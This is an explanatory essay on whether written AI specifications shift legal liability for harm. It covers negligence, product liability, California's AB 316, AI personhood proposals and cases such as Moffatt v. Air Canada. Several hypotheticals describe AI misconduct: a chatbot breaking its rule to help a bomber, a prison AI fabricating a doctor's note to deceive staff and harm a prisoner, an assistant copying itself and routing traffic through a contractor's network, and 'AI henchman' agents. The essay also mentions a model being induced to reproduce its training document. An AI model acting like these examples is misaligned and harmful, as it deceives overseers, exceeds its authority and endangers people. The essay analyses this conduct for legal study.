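# Written duties for AI and the legal responsibility of developers

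## What written duties for AI are, and what a legal duty is

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its AI model should behave. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version the Model Spec. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, calls its version a constitution. Such documents contain rules that the model should follow, such as refusing certain requests, admitting what it cannot do, and leaving calls to the police to humans. These rules are written duties, at least in their wording. It is an open question whether they affect who is legally responsible when an AI causes harm.

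Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to build a bomb and asks how much explosive to buy. The developer's specification requires the model to refuse, but it does the calculation. The man builds the bomb, and the blast injures a passer-by. She can sue him, but he is in prison and has no money, so she looks for someone else to sue. The developer wrote the rule and trained the model that broke it, and another company may have put the model into the app the man used. The developer's lawyers can cite the rule as proof that the company forbade exactly this, while the passer-by's lawyers can cite it as proof that the company foresaw the danger. Neither side is misreading the rule, and how much it helps either of them depends on the legal basis of her claim.

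### The Model Spec and the constitution

OpenAI released a first draft of the Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it often, including its rules on self-harm. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a larger revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which rebuilt the guidance around five values. The model should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care.

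The core of the Model Spec is a ranking of instructions that OpenAI calls the chain of command. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation. The lower levels are, in descending order, OpenAI's own system-level instructions, instructions from businesses that build on the model, instructions from users, and guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI calls those businesses "developers", but in what follows the developer is the company that trains the model, and a deployer is a business that builds the model into its own service. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, though the wording of particular rules has changed.

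The ordering leaves the top two levels with OpenAI. A deployer can confine the model to recipes, but it cannot switch off the rule against helping with bombs. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says it writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, while its customers direct the model's work inside those boundaries. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that anyone at the company can propose a change, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that the legal department is among those that give input before a cross-departmental group approves the result.

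Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026. In the preface, the company credits Amanda Askell as the primary author, with Joe Carlsmith writing significant parts, and thanks several Claude models for their contributions, so some of the drafters were also the addressees. The constitution includes a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, but Anthropic relies less on fixed rules than OpenAI does. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI writes rules of action, while Anthropic stresses character and virtue. This could matter in court, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a model obeyed "refuse" and much harder to tell whether it showed good judgment. OpenAI wants its rules to be checkable in this way, and one of its drafting principles is that two readers should be able to agree whether an answer falls inside or outside the lines, except for judgment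 calls at the margin.

The companies also differ in their intended audience. Anthropic writes primarily for Claude. OpenAI names humans as the primary audience of the Model Spec, although most of the text directly instructs the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that since October 2026 OpenAI has addressed those instructions to "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

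The rules are often concrete. Under OpenAI's October 2025 text, the model should refuse to help with illicit behavior. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to build a spherical bomb one meter in radius and asks for its volume. The model should decline, even though the formula is in school textbooks and the model may give it to someone who asks the same question without announcing a plan. The same edition says the model should be explicit when it fails to carry out an instruction, and in August 2026 OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI also bars the model from acting as a whistleblower on its own initiative, though the company itself may refer dangerous cases to the police after human review. Anthropic wants Claude always to point users to emergency services when a life is at risk, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’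 and hints at chatbot consciousness*.

Neither company describes its document as binding a court or moving liability to anyone. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and a public framework. Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority", but only over its vision for Claude and its other guidance and training. OpenAI does list protection from "legal and reputational harm" among the goals behind the Model Spec, which is a reason to want well-behaved models but doesn't settle who pays when a model behaves badly. The documents' clearest legal effect is on copyright, which both companies gave up so that anyone could reuse the texts.

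### How the text shapes the model, and where it fails to

A developer has to turn these sentences into behavior indirectly, because they do not run as code. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* says that models are "not explicitly programmed" but learn from a broad range of data.

Developers apply such a document mainly during training. They can generate example conversations that fit the document, or rank several answers to the same question by how well they fit it. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers like the preferred ones become more probable. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly both to generate examples and to rank answers. A developer can also put text in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, but the constitution is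 too long for that to be convenient. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts it at more than 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), over ten times the length of the system prompt that Anthropic had published for its model Claude Opus 4.5. Willison also recounts that the document first came to light in late 2025, when Richard Weiss got that model to reproduce a long text about Claude's values that was not in its prompt. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the text in training. A model can therefore absorb a specification well enough to recite it, though this doesn't show that the model will follow it.

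In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), that defines "model specification" to include the system prompt, any constitution that a developer uses in training, and the instructions to the human raters whose feedback trains the model. Under that definition, the public document is only part of the specification, and a plaintiff may most want to see one of the other parts.

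OpenAI is frank that its models depart from the text. Its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a sentence that the German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) still quotes from the October 2026 edition. In its March 2026 account OpenAI gives four reasons:

- Training may lag behind the document. OpenAI usually aims the text at somewhere between the present and three months ahead, so some rules cover behavior that it has yet to train.
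- Training can teach the wrong thing by accident. OpenAI treats this as a serious bug.
- Training cannot cover every situation. Real users produce a long tail of odd cases that appear only at scale.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

Anthropic also warns that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and commits to publishing the discrepancies, for instance in the technical reports released with its models.

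In a lawsuit, a developer can use these admissions to argue that nobody should read the rule as a guarantee, and a plaintiff can use them to argue that the developer knew the rule would sometimes fail and released the model anyway. OpenAI has also published tests that measure how closely its models follow the Model Spec, so it has at least some idea of where they fail. Under the October 2025 text, a model should follow only the edition on which OpenAI trained it and ignore earlier and later ones, so anyone comparing a rule with a model's conduct needs to use that edition.

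### What makes a duty legal

A legal duty needs someone who owes it, someone who can enforce it, and assets or penalties behind it. For example, a landlord has a duty to keep the stairs safe, an injured tenant can sue, and the landlord's property and insurance cover the judgment. The party that owes the duty doesn't have to be human. A corporation can owe duties because people can sue it and it has money to lose.

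The rule against helping with bombs meets none of the conditions for a legal duty if the model is supposed to owe it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that under current law an AI system is property and lacks legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights or bear duties. Such a system "bears no duties" and nobody can sue it. OpenAI can enforce the rule in a loose sense, by retraining or withdrawing the model, but the passer-by can do neither. The model also has no bank account, license or liberty to lose.

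One can still say that an AI broke a rule, or even the law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, will become "de facto" subjects of law, because their actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. This claim concerns conduct and does not settle who must pay when an AI breaks the law.

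The developer, by contrast, is a company with assets, and courts and regulators can act against it. But its legal duties come mainly from legislation, court decisions and contracts, and it would owe most of them even if it had never written a specification.

### The basic terms of liability

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take the reasonable care they owed. The passer-by would have to show that the developer owed care to people like her, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this failure caused her injury. Her case depends on the company's conduct, including what it knew, how it tested the model, and what further precautions would have cost. A developer that took every reasonable precaution is not negligent, even if the model caused serious harm.

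Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. In product claims, the injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. American lawyers sort defects into three kinds. If one glass bottle leaves the factory with a crack its maker never intended, it has a manufacturing defect. If the maker's drawings call for glass too thin to hold the pressure, every bottle has a design defect. If the bottle is sound but bursts when frozen, and the label doesn't warn against freezing, the claim is failure to warn. In practice, American courts commonly judge designs and warnings by what was reasonable, which makes strict liability much more like negligence. There is also some doubt whether product liability fits AI. Mukherjee and Chang point out that the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, frames product liability around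 tangible goods, and that neither its product rules nor its rules on careless conduct account for a partly autonomous thing that creates risks of its own.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. If a delivery driver negligently runs someone over on the job, the employer is liable even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver carefully. Courts long ago applied the idea to corporations, which can act only through people. Vicarious liability ordinarily requires that the one who acted committed a legal wrong, which is hard to apply when software did the acting.

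Comparative fault divides responsibility, in percentages, among everyone to blame. Suppose the passer-by's losses come to $1 million, and a jury puts 70% of the fault on the bomber, 20% on the developer and 10% on the deployer. (Some courts would leave a deliberate wrongdoer out of the division.) If each is liable only for its own share and the bomber pays nothing, she collects only $300,000 of the $1 million: $200,000 from the developer and $100,000 from the deployer. Some places let her collect the whole sum from one defendant, which must then pursue the others. Elsewhere, she loses $100,000 for every ten percentage points of fault that the developer shifts onto the bomber.

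### What "shifting responsibility" can mean

People who say that a specification shifts responsibility may have quite different events in mind, and the passer-by would fare differently in each.

They may mean that the blame passes to the AI. On this view, the model disobeyed its instructions, much as a rogue employee disobeys company policy. This would be the worst result for the passer-by, because nobody would pay the AI's share of the damages unless legislators provided a fund or an insurer to cover it.

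Or they may mean that the blame passes to another person. For example, the developer wrote a sensible rule, but a user tricked the model into breaking it, or a deployer changed a default that it should have left alone. The passer-by can then recover only from the user or deployer, so the result depends on whether that defendant can pay. The chain of command is relevant evidence because it records which settings a deployer or user could change and which ones only the developer could.

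The remaining possibility is that the developer remains at fault but gains a defense or an immunity, as in Lummis's bill. Suppose a doctor relies on a wrong dosage from an AI system and a patient is harmed. Under the bill as introduced, the developer would be immune from the patient's civil claim if it had published its model specification and a technical description of the model, and had given professionals clear documentation of the model's known limits. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. This is a safe harbor, a statutory protection for those who meet stated conditions. It does not depend on a finding that the doctor was at fault, so if the doctor was careful, the patient bears the loss.

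A written duty can also add to the developer's liability. Mukherjee and Chang worry that an AI's autonomy shields the people around it by obscuring the foresight and intent on which liability often depends. A specification removes some of that protection because it is a dated record, in the company's own words, of the harms it foresaw and the behavior it thought safe. For example, a company whose specification includes a worked example about a bomb one meter in radius would have trouble persuading a jury that it never considered the question. If the specification is public, customers and regulators may also treat it as a promise.

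## Whether the AI itself can be held responsible

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. While booking a flight there from Vancouver on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which excluded claims made after the trip. Moffatt flew, applied within the 90 days, exchanged emails with the airline for months, and then brought a small claim in British Columbia.

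In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this as suggesting "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

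As Rivers reports it, the airline's argument put the chatbot in the same class as its human staff. "Separate legal entity" is his phrase, so it goes a little too far to say, as people sometimes do, that the airline claimed its chatbot was a legal person. The argument is poor even for human staff, because of vicarious liability. It was also a modest case, in which an employee represented the airline and the airline relied on contract terms that it never produced. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

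Still, the facts resemble those of a developer whose model breaks its specification. Air Canada had the correct rule on its website, but its chatbot contradicted it, and the airline was still held liable. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and he found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. A developer with records of its training and testing could give much more evidence about whether it took reasonable care, but those records would not help it argue that the chatbot was to blame instead of the company.

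### California's bar on the autonomy defense

The California Legislature put a version of this answer into law with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that an AI caused harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not assert that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rule applies to developers, deployers and users.

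In California, then, the developer in the bomb example cannot defend against the passer-by's claim by arguing that it told the model to refuse and that the model, acting on its own, did not.

It is not clear that anyone was about to use this defense. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), a May analysis, the bill removed a "theoretical defense" that no one seemed to have used in California and that would probably have failed anyway. Supporters expected companies to try it. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, cited the Canadian case in *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter urging the governor to sign. It also cited the chatbot company Glimpse AI, which had declined to moderate its chatbot's talk about suicide. Glimpse said, in reply to a complaint rather than a lawsuit, that this would be "censorship"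 of the AI's "language and thoughts". The institute compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog, and added that an AI carries no liability insurance.

TechNet, a technology trade group, raised the opponents' more serious objection. It argued that the bill would amount to strict liability because it would take away arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The committee answered that the bill did not change the basis of liability. The Senate then amended the bill, and the institute reports that the amendments removed the opposition. The enacted text includes a subdivision that was not in the version the committee analyzed, and it addresses much of TechNet's complaint. Under it, a defendant may still present any other affirmative defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, as well as evidence about the comparative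 fault of "any other person or entity".

AB 316 removes one defense to the passer-by's claim but gives her no new claim. She must still prove negligence or some other ground of liability, and the developer can still try to show that it was careful. The developer can also argue that it could not have foreseen what the model did, which is close to the forbidden argument that the model acted on its own. Both arguments may rest on the same facts and the same expert witness. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee, which examined the bill first, expected defendants to argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably and understood the bill as an attempt to foreclose that argument, but the final text allows defendants to raise foreseeability. A judge could probably separate the two arguments by admitting evidence about what the company was able to know and excluding appeals to the machine's independence as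 such, but this won't always be easy.

The foreseeability argument works best for strange harms that no rule mentions, because a specification that mentions a harm is a record that the company foresaw it.

### Bills about labels: Ohio and Missouri

Two state bills go further by addressing how companies describe their models. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, labeling an AI system "aligned," "ethically trained," or "value locked" would not "on its own" excuse or reduce its owner's or developer's liability. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* contains nearly the same clause.

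The qualifier "on its own" in the Ohio clause means that a developer would get no credit for merely describing its AI with an adjective, but nothing in the clause prevents it from offering its specification, the training that applied it and its test results as evidence of what it did. Both bills would make owners responsible for demonstrating adequate safety features, and owners would need this kind of evidence to do so.

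Both bills would also bar holding the AI itself responsible. Under Ohio's version, an AI system cannot bear liability, and any attempt to hold it liable is void. Missouri's version covers "fault or liability", and it also voids any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system. The word "fault" matters because a jury that applies comparative fault should assign no percentage to an AI that cannot bear fault. Under Ohio's wording, a defense lawyer could argue that the jury may assign the AI a share as long as nobody tries to collect it from the AI. That reading is strained, but adding "fault" to Ohio's bill would exclude it.

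Both bills place responsibility for harm first on the "owner or user who directed or employed" the AI, even if someone misused it. The developer may be liable for a defect in design, construction or instructions, but a user's misuse does not count against the developer without proof of negligence or a design defect. Responsibility for the passer-by's harm would therefore fall first on the penniless bomber. She might argue that the developer is also an owner, because Ohio's definition covers anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" the system.

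Introduced bills are not legally binding. In October 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) listed only one action for the Ohio bill, its introduction on September 23. The bill lapses if the legislature does not pass it before the 2025–2026 session ends. The Missouri text is also an introduced version, and it resembles a bill from 2025. The enacted laws closest to these bills are narrower. Mukherjee and Chang cite statutes in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) that bar personhood for AI, but neither those statutes nor AB 316 deals with labels.

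### What a share for the AI would be worth

A great deal of money can depend on whether a jury may assign fault to an AI. In California negligence cases, the parties at fault are jointly liable for economic loss, such as medical bills and lost wages, so the victim can collect all of it from any one of them. Each party owes only its own percentage of non-economic loss, such as pain and disfigurement.

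Suppose a third party suffers $2 million in economic loss and $8 million in non-economic loss. The jury wants to assign 50% of the fault to the AI, 30% to the developer and 20% to an insolvent user. The result depends on what happens to the AI's 50%.

| | The AI keeps its 50% | The 50% is split in the ratio 30 to 20 | The developer takes the 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of fault | 30% | 60% | 80% |
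| Economic loss it pays | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Non-economic loss it pays | $2.4m | $4.8m | $6.4m |
| Developer's total | $4.4m | $6.8m | $8.4m |
| Loss left with the victim | $5.6m | $3.2m | $1.6m |

If the AI can be assigned a share of responsibility, the developer saves $4 million and the victim loses the same amount, because the AI has no money to pay. The developer's conduct is the same in every column. The saving comes entirely from non-economic loss, since the developer would owe all of the economic loss whatever percentage the jury gave the AI. The AI's share therefore matters most when the victim's pain or disfigurement is severe and the bills are comparatively small.

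In California, AB 316 should rule out the first column, because giving the AI a percentage amounts to the autonomy defense. A developer might argue that the AI falls under the words "any other person or entity", since the statute does not define "entity". That argument looks weak, because the Legislature defined AI as a "system" and the developer's reading would let the exception undo much of the rule. The parties are more likely to fight over the other two columns, with the developer trying to shift as much of the 50% as it can to the user.

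Strict product liability apportions losses differently. The Assembly privacy committee notes that joint and several liability applies in some contexts, including strict products cases, so one responsible party may have to compensate the victim in full. If a court treated the model as a product and applied that rule to the whole loss, the developer could owe all $10 million, and assigning a percentage of fault to the AI would not reduce that amount. The committee thought this would be a strong remedy for plaintiffs but could also limit innovation. The rule is easiest to apply among companies that made and sold the same defective product. Whether it also makes them pay a criminal user's share is disputed.

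### Legal duties without rights

Many of the scholars who want to give AI systems legal duties are trying to increase accountability. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) discusses future agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer. The paper calls an agent an "AI henchman" if it is perfectly loyal to its user but has no built-in respect for the law. Such an agent would avoid crimes likely to get its user into trouble and commit others whenever they served the user's interests.

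Under their proposal, the law would impose duties directly on AI agents and, in at least some high-stakes settings, require people to design those agents to obey. An agent would become a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights. The law already separates the two in the other direction, for instance by protecting children's rights while expecting less of them than of adults. To the objection that an AI is merely a tool, they reply that we blame the stabber rather than the knife, but that if a knife could perceive an imminent murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation of the idea, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a partial precedent in Spanish law, which already recognizes some legal actors without full personhood.

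If legislators adopted this, some written duties would become legal ones. O'Keefe and colleagues cite early industry steps in this direction: the Model Spec's rule that OpenAI's models must comply with applicable laws, and similar language in an earlier Anthropic constitution.

They expect that giving AI agents duties would not reduce the developer's liability. Ascribing duties to AI agents, they write, "is not to deflect moral and legal accountability for their developers and users". They would have legislators add duties for the humans. Developing or using an AI henchman might count as a failure to take reasonable care. The law might also hold the agent's principal (the person or company for whom it acts) strictly liable for the agent's wrongs, and make a reckless developer pay punitive damages.

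*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) gives a reason to expect more liability if AI has legal duties. Vicarious liability ordinarily depends on a wrong by the agent, and an AI without duties cannot commit one. If the model had a legal duty and breached it, a person harmed by the breach could argue that the model committed a tort and that its principal must pay, without proving that the principal was careless. Courts could reach the same result by asking whether a human who did what the AI did would have broken the law. O'Keefe thinks this would work badly once AI agents do things that no human can do, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once or delegating work to copies of themselves. Agency law determines whether the developer is the model's principal.

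The figures in the table show where the proposal could go wrong. Once an AI has a real legal duty, it can be legally at fault and could be assigned a percentage of the fault. But the AI may well have no property to pay with. A state that imposed the duties without saying who pays for a breach could end up in the first column. The legislature could prevent this by including one sentence in the statute that assigns the AI's share to its principal.

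A gap in responsibility can also arise when nobody tries to blame the AI. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a state prison. To punish a prisoner, it fabricates a doctor's note and has the pharmacist withhold his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. He could have sued a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, but that statute allows suits only against a "person". The state is immune, and the AI deceived the medical staff, so he has no one to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues would keep AI agents out of such posts unless someone had shown that the agents reliably follow the law. They also suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government directly for harm caused by lawless AI agents under its control.

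### Personhood with assets or insurance

One way to address an AI's inability to pay damages is to require it to be insured. Mukherjee and Chang describe proposals to treat an advanced AI like a company with limited liability. The AI would be a legal person and would have to carry insurance for its victims, while its human creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. In 2017, the European Parliament recommended exploring a similar idea, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The insured-AI proposal would reduce developers' liability, because a merely careless developer would owe the victim nothing and would at most bear the cost of the insurance.

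In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) offer a more careful design. They start with a problem that the table omits. Nobody can blame "the AI" without knowing which AI it was. In their opening example, someone lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, and the copies consult models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been running through a defense contractor's network. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and the rest reportedly stayed within the user's instructions. A jury that wanted to assign 50% of the responsibility to the AI would first have to decide how many AIs there were.

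Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Every act on its behalf would need a digital certificate, so a victim could trace the act to the A-corp and then to its owners without working out which copy of an AI system was involved. An A-corp could not avoid liability by arguing that one of its sub-agents had exceeded its authority. Liability is also meant to deter the AI systems themselves. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so one that manages an A-corp has a reason to avoid paying damages, whether or not it is conscious.

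An A-corp would limit its owners' liability to the value of their stake, as an ordinary corporation does. Courts could reach the owners' other assets if they had given the A-corp too little capital or had used it to hide a fraud. A developer that negligently created a harmful AI would remain liable even if the harm came through an A-corp. A developer that was not at fault would not have to answer with all its assets for every wrong its A-corp committed. Arbel and colleagues would accept more liability for owners, even unlimited liability, if experience showed a need for it.

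If an A-corp takes the AI's place in the table, with 50% of the fault, and it or its insurer can pay its share, the victim collects $8.4 million. She collects the same amount when the developer takes on the AI's half, but with an A-corp the developer pays at most $4.4 million. If the A-corp has no assets or insurance, she collects only that $4.4 million, so her recovery depends heavily on how much capital or insurance the law requires. An A-corp would also fit AB 316's phrase "any other person or entity" far better than a bare model does, so California could weaken its own rule by recognizing A-corps. Ohio's bill, by contrast, would forbid AI systems to own property or manage companies, and it would let plaintiffs reach a parent company that had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, would allow corporate structures for AI if needed, provided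 that any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules that bind other companies.

The case for AI personhood is stronger where there is no developer or owner to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares ownerless AI agents to ships. A ship can do immense harm while its owner is far away, so the law lets a claimant sue the ship itself and have it arrested. Treating an ownerless agent the same way would not reduce a developer's liability if no developer could be sued anyway. But a ship is worth suing because it is a valuable object that a court can seize, and an AI agent may own nothing.

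The opposite approach is to stop ownerless agents from operating. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), every obligation attaches to a legal person, and nobody can register an agent whose ownership is ambiguous. If an agent loses its owner, its authority ends when its credential expires. The paper leaves open whether the law should one day recognize such agents as persons. Neither approach matters much to a claim against OpenAI or Anthropic, because the passer-by could easily find either company.

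### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang prefer not to make the AI a defendant at all. They warn that legal personhood for AI could create new liability shields for the humans involved, and they propose "operational agency", a method for using an AI's conduct as evidence about the people behind it. A court would use the goals the system pursued as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. It would then map the causal links between the AI systems and the developers, deployers and users, and divide responsibility among the humans and companies, assigning none to the AI.

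One of their cases shows why this could help. In October 2023, a driverless car run by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian, who became trapped underneath it. The car's sensors had tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision and began a standard safety maneuver, so the car pulled over, dragging the pedestrian along. There was no driver to blame, and the car was following its programming. It is more useful to ask what the maneuver reveals about its designers, and whether they should have planned for someone trapped under the car, than to ask whether the car was at fault.

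Under this approach a developer could not reduce its liability by assigning part of it to the AI. It might reduce it by showing evidence of good safeguards, since Mukherjee and Chang describe their framework as both a sword and a shield, and a developer with such safeguards should look more careful than one without them. A specification would presumably count as part of the safety architecture, but only to the extent that training had made it effective. A rule that the model regularly breaks does little to show care, and is fairly good evidence that the developer foresaw the risk. Using an AI's goals as a stand-in for intent seems harder to justify. Arbel and colleagues point out that those goals emerge from training, instructions and accumulated memories that no human fully controls, so a bad goal in the model may be weak evidence of what anyone at the company wanted.

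Mukherjee and Chang also give an example of what can happen when the law does not hold the machine responsible. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors saw no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. This was a criminal case, where guilt is harder to prove than negligence is in a civil one, and federal investigators did find that the driver had been distracted. But prosecutors could not charge the software and did not charge Uber, so only the driver was held criminally responsible.

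## When a model breaks its own written rules

The passer-by cannot sue the model, but its failure to follow the specification may help her sue the developer. The specification required the model to refuse to help with bombs, and it helped. Her lawyers could argue that the developer supplied a defective product, because the model did not turn out as the developer intended. If a court agreed, it would not matter how carefully the developer had trained the model. But this claim applies only to products, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is one.

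### Is a chatbot a product?

The best-known ruling comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in 2024. According to Fortune (2026), he had been having sexualized conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that their app, Character.AI, was a service.

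In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. As McWaters and Stubblefield explain in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026), she treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia's complaints about design were that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. She also complained about what the characters had said, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Although words had done the harm, Conway did not reject the product claims, because the alleged design defects had made the harmful exchanges possible.

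Conway let Garcia's claims for product defects, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment proceed. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and dropped Google's parent company from the case, but kept Google in it as an alleged component maker. A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death.

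The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at that stage. Garcia's lawyers went further than Conway. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), they announced that the outputs "are not protected speech". FIRE, a free-speech organization, wanted an appeals court to take up the question at once. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), it warned that early decisions about a new technology influence later ones. Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal.

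In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. Fortune reported that the filings contained no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, so it remains one trial judge's reading of Florida law.

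Courts have long been reluctant to treat information as a product. Some readers of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* became severely ill after eating mushrooms they found using the book, and a federal appeals court rejected their product claims against the publisher. Yet courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, finds such distinctions unhelpful for AI, which has already misidentified a mushroom, leading to someone's hospitalization. She proposes that courts ask whether the reasons for product liability apply. A company that makes goods in bulk can test them and spread the cost of injuries through its prices, while its customers can rarely prove what went wrong in the factory. These reasons seem to apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets to everyone on the same underlying code. An AI agent trained further on one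 law firm's files would look more like a service.

The opposing view also has support. McWaters and Stubblefield write that for decades the law treated software as a service and dealt with its faults mainly through contracts. In 2023 a California state court held that social media platforms are not products. According to Sharkey, the court reasoned that a product is static, whereas each user experiences a platform differently. That reasoning fits chatbots even better, since they compose a new answer for every user. The court still let negligence claims continue, and in March 2026 a California jury found social media companies negligent in how they designed and ran their platforms. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes this verdict as applying "product liability logic" to algorithms, but a finding of negligence doesn't require a product.

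OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In California, a court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February 2026, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports. McWaters and Stubblefield see a sign of the courts' sympathies in the name of the proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). But the name does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product, and the coordination order halted further proceedings on pleading challenges, the stage at which a judge would normally first rule on that question.

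Legislators could settle whether AI software is a product. A New Jersey bill would treat AI chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable (EPIC, *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*), and the European Union has added software to its definition of a product.

Conway's distinction could support either the passer-by or the developer. The passer-by's lawyers would argue that the model's refusal mechanism failed, which is a defect in how the app works. The developer would argue that the injury came from a calculation, which is information, like the contents of the mushroom book. Conway was willing to look behind the words at the features that produced them, which helps the passer-by somewhat. But a failure to refuse consists of the words themselves, unlike a missing age check, which a plaintiff can point to without quoting any conversation.

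### The specification as a blueprint

If a court treats the model as a product, a departure from its intended design is a manufacturing defect under section 2(a) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, "even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing the product. A customer hurt by a cracked bottle can show the defect by comparing the bottle with its design, without proving that anyone at the factory was careless.

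The passer-by would treat the specification as the blueprint. She would argue that the developer wrote down how the model should behave, trained it to behave that way, and released a model that behaved otherwise. OpenAI's acknowledgment that its models still fall short of the Model Spec would then come close to admitting a defect. She would not have to find the fault in the training or show that a better method existed. She would still have to prove that the model's help caused her injury, which would be difficult if the bomber could have found the same formula in a textbook.

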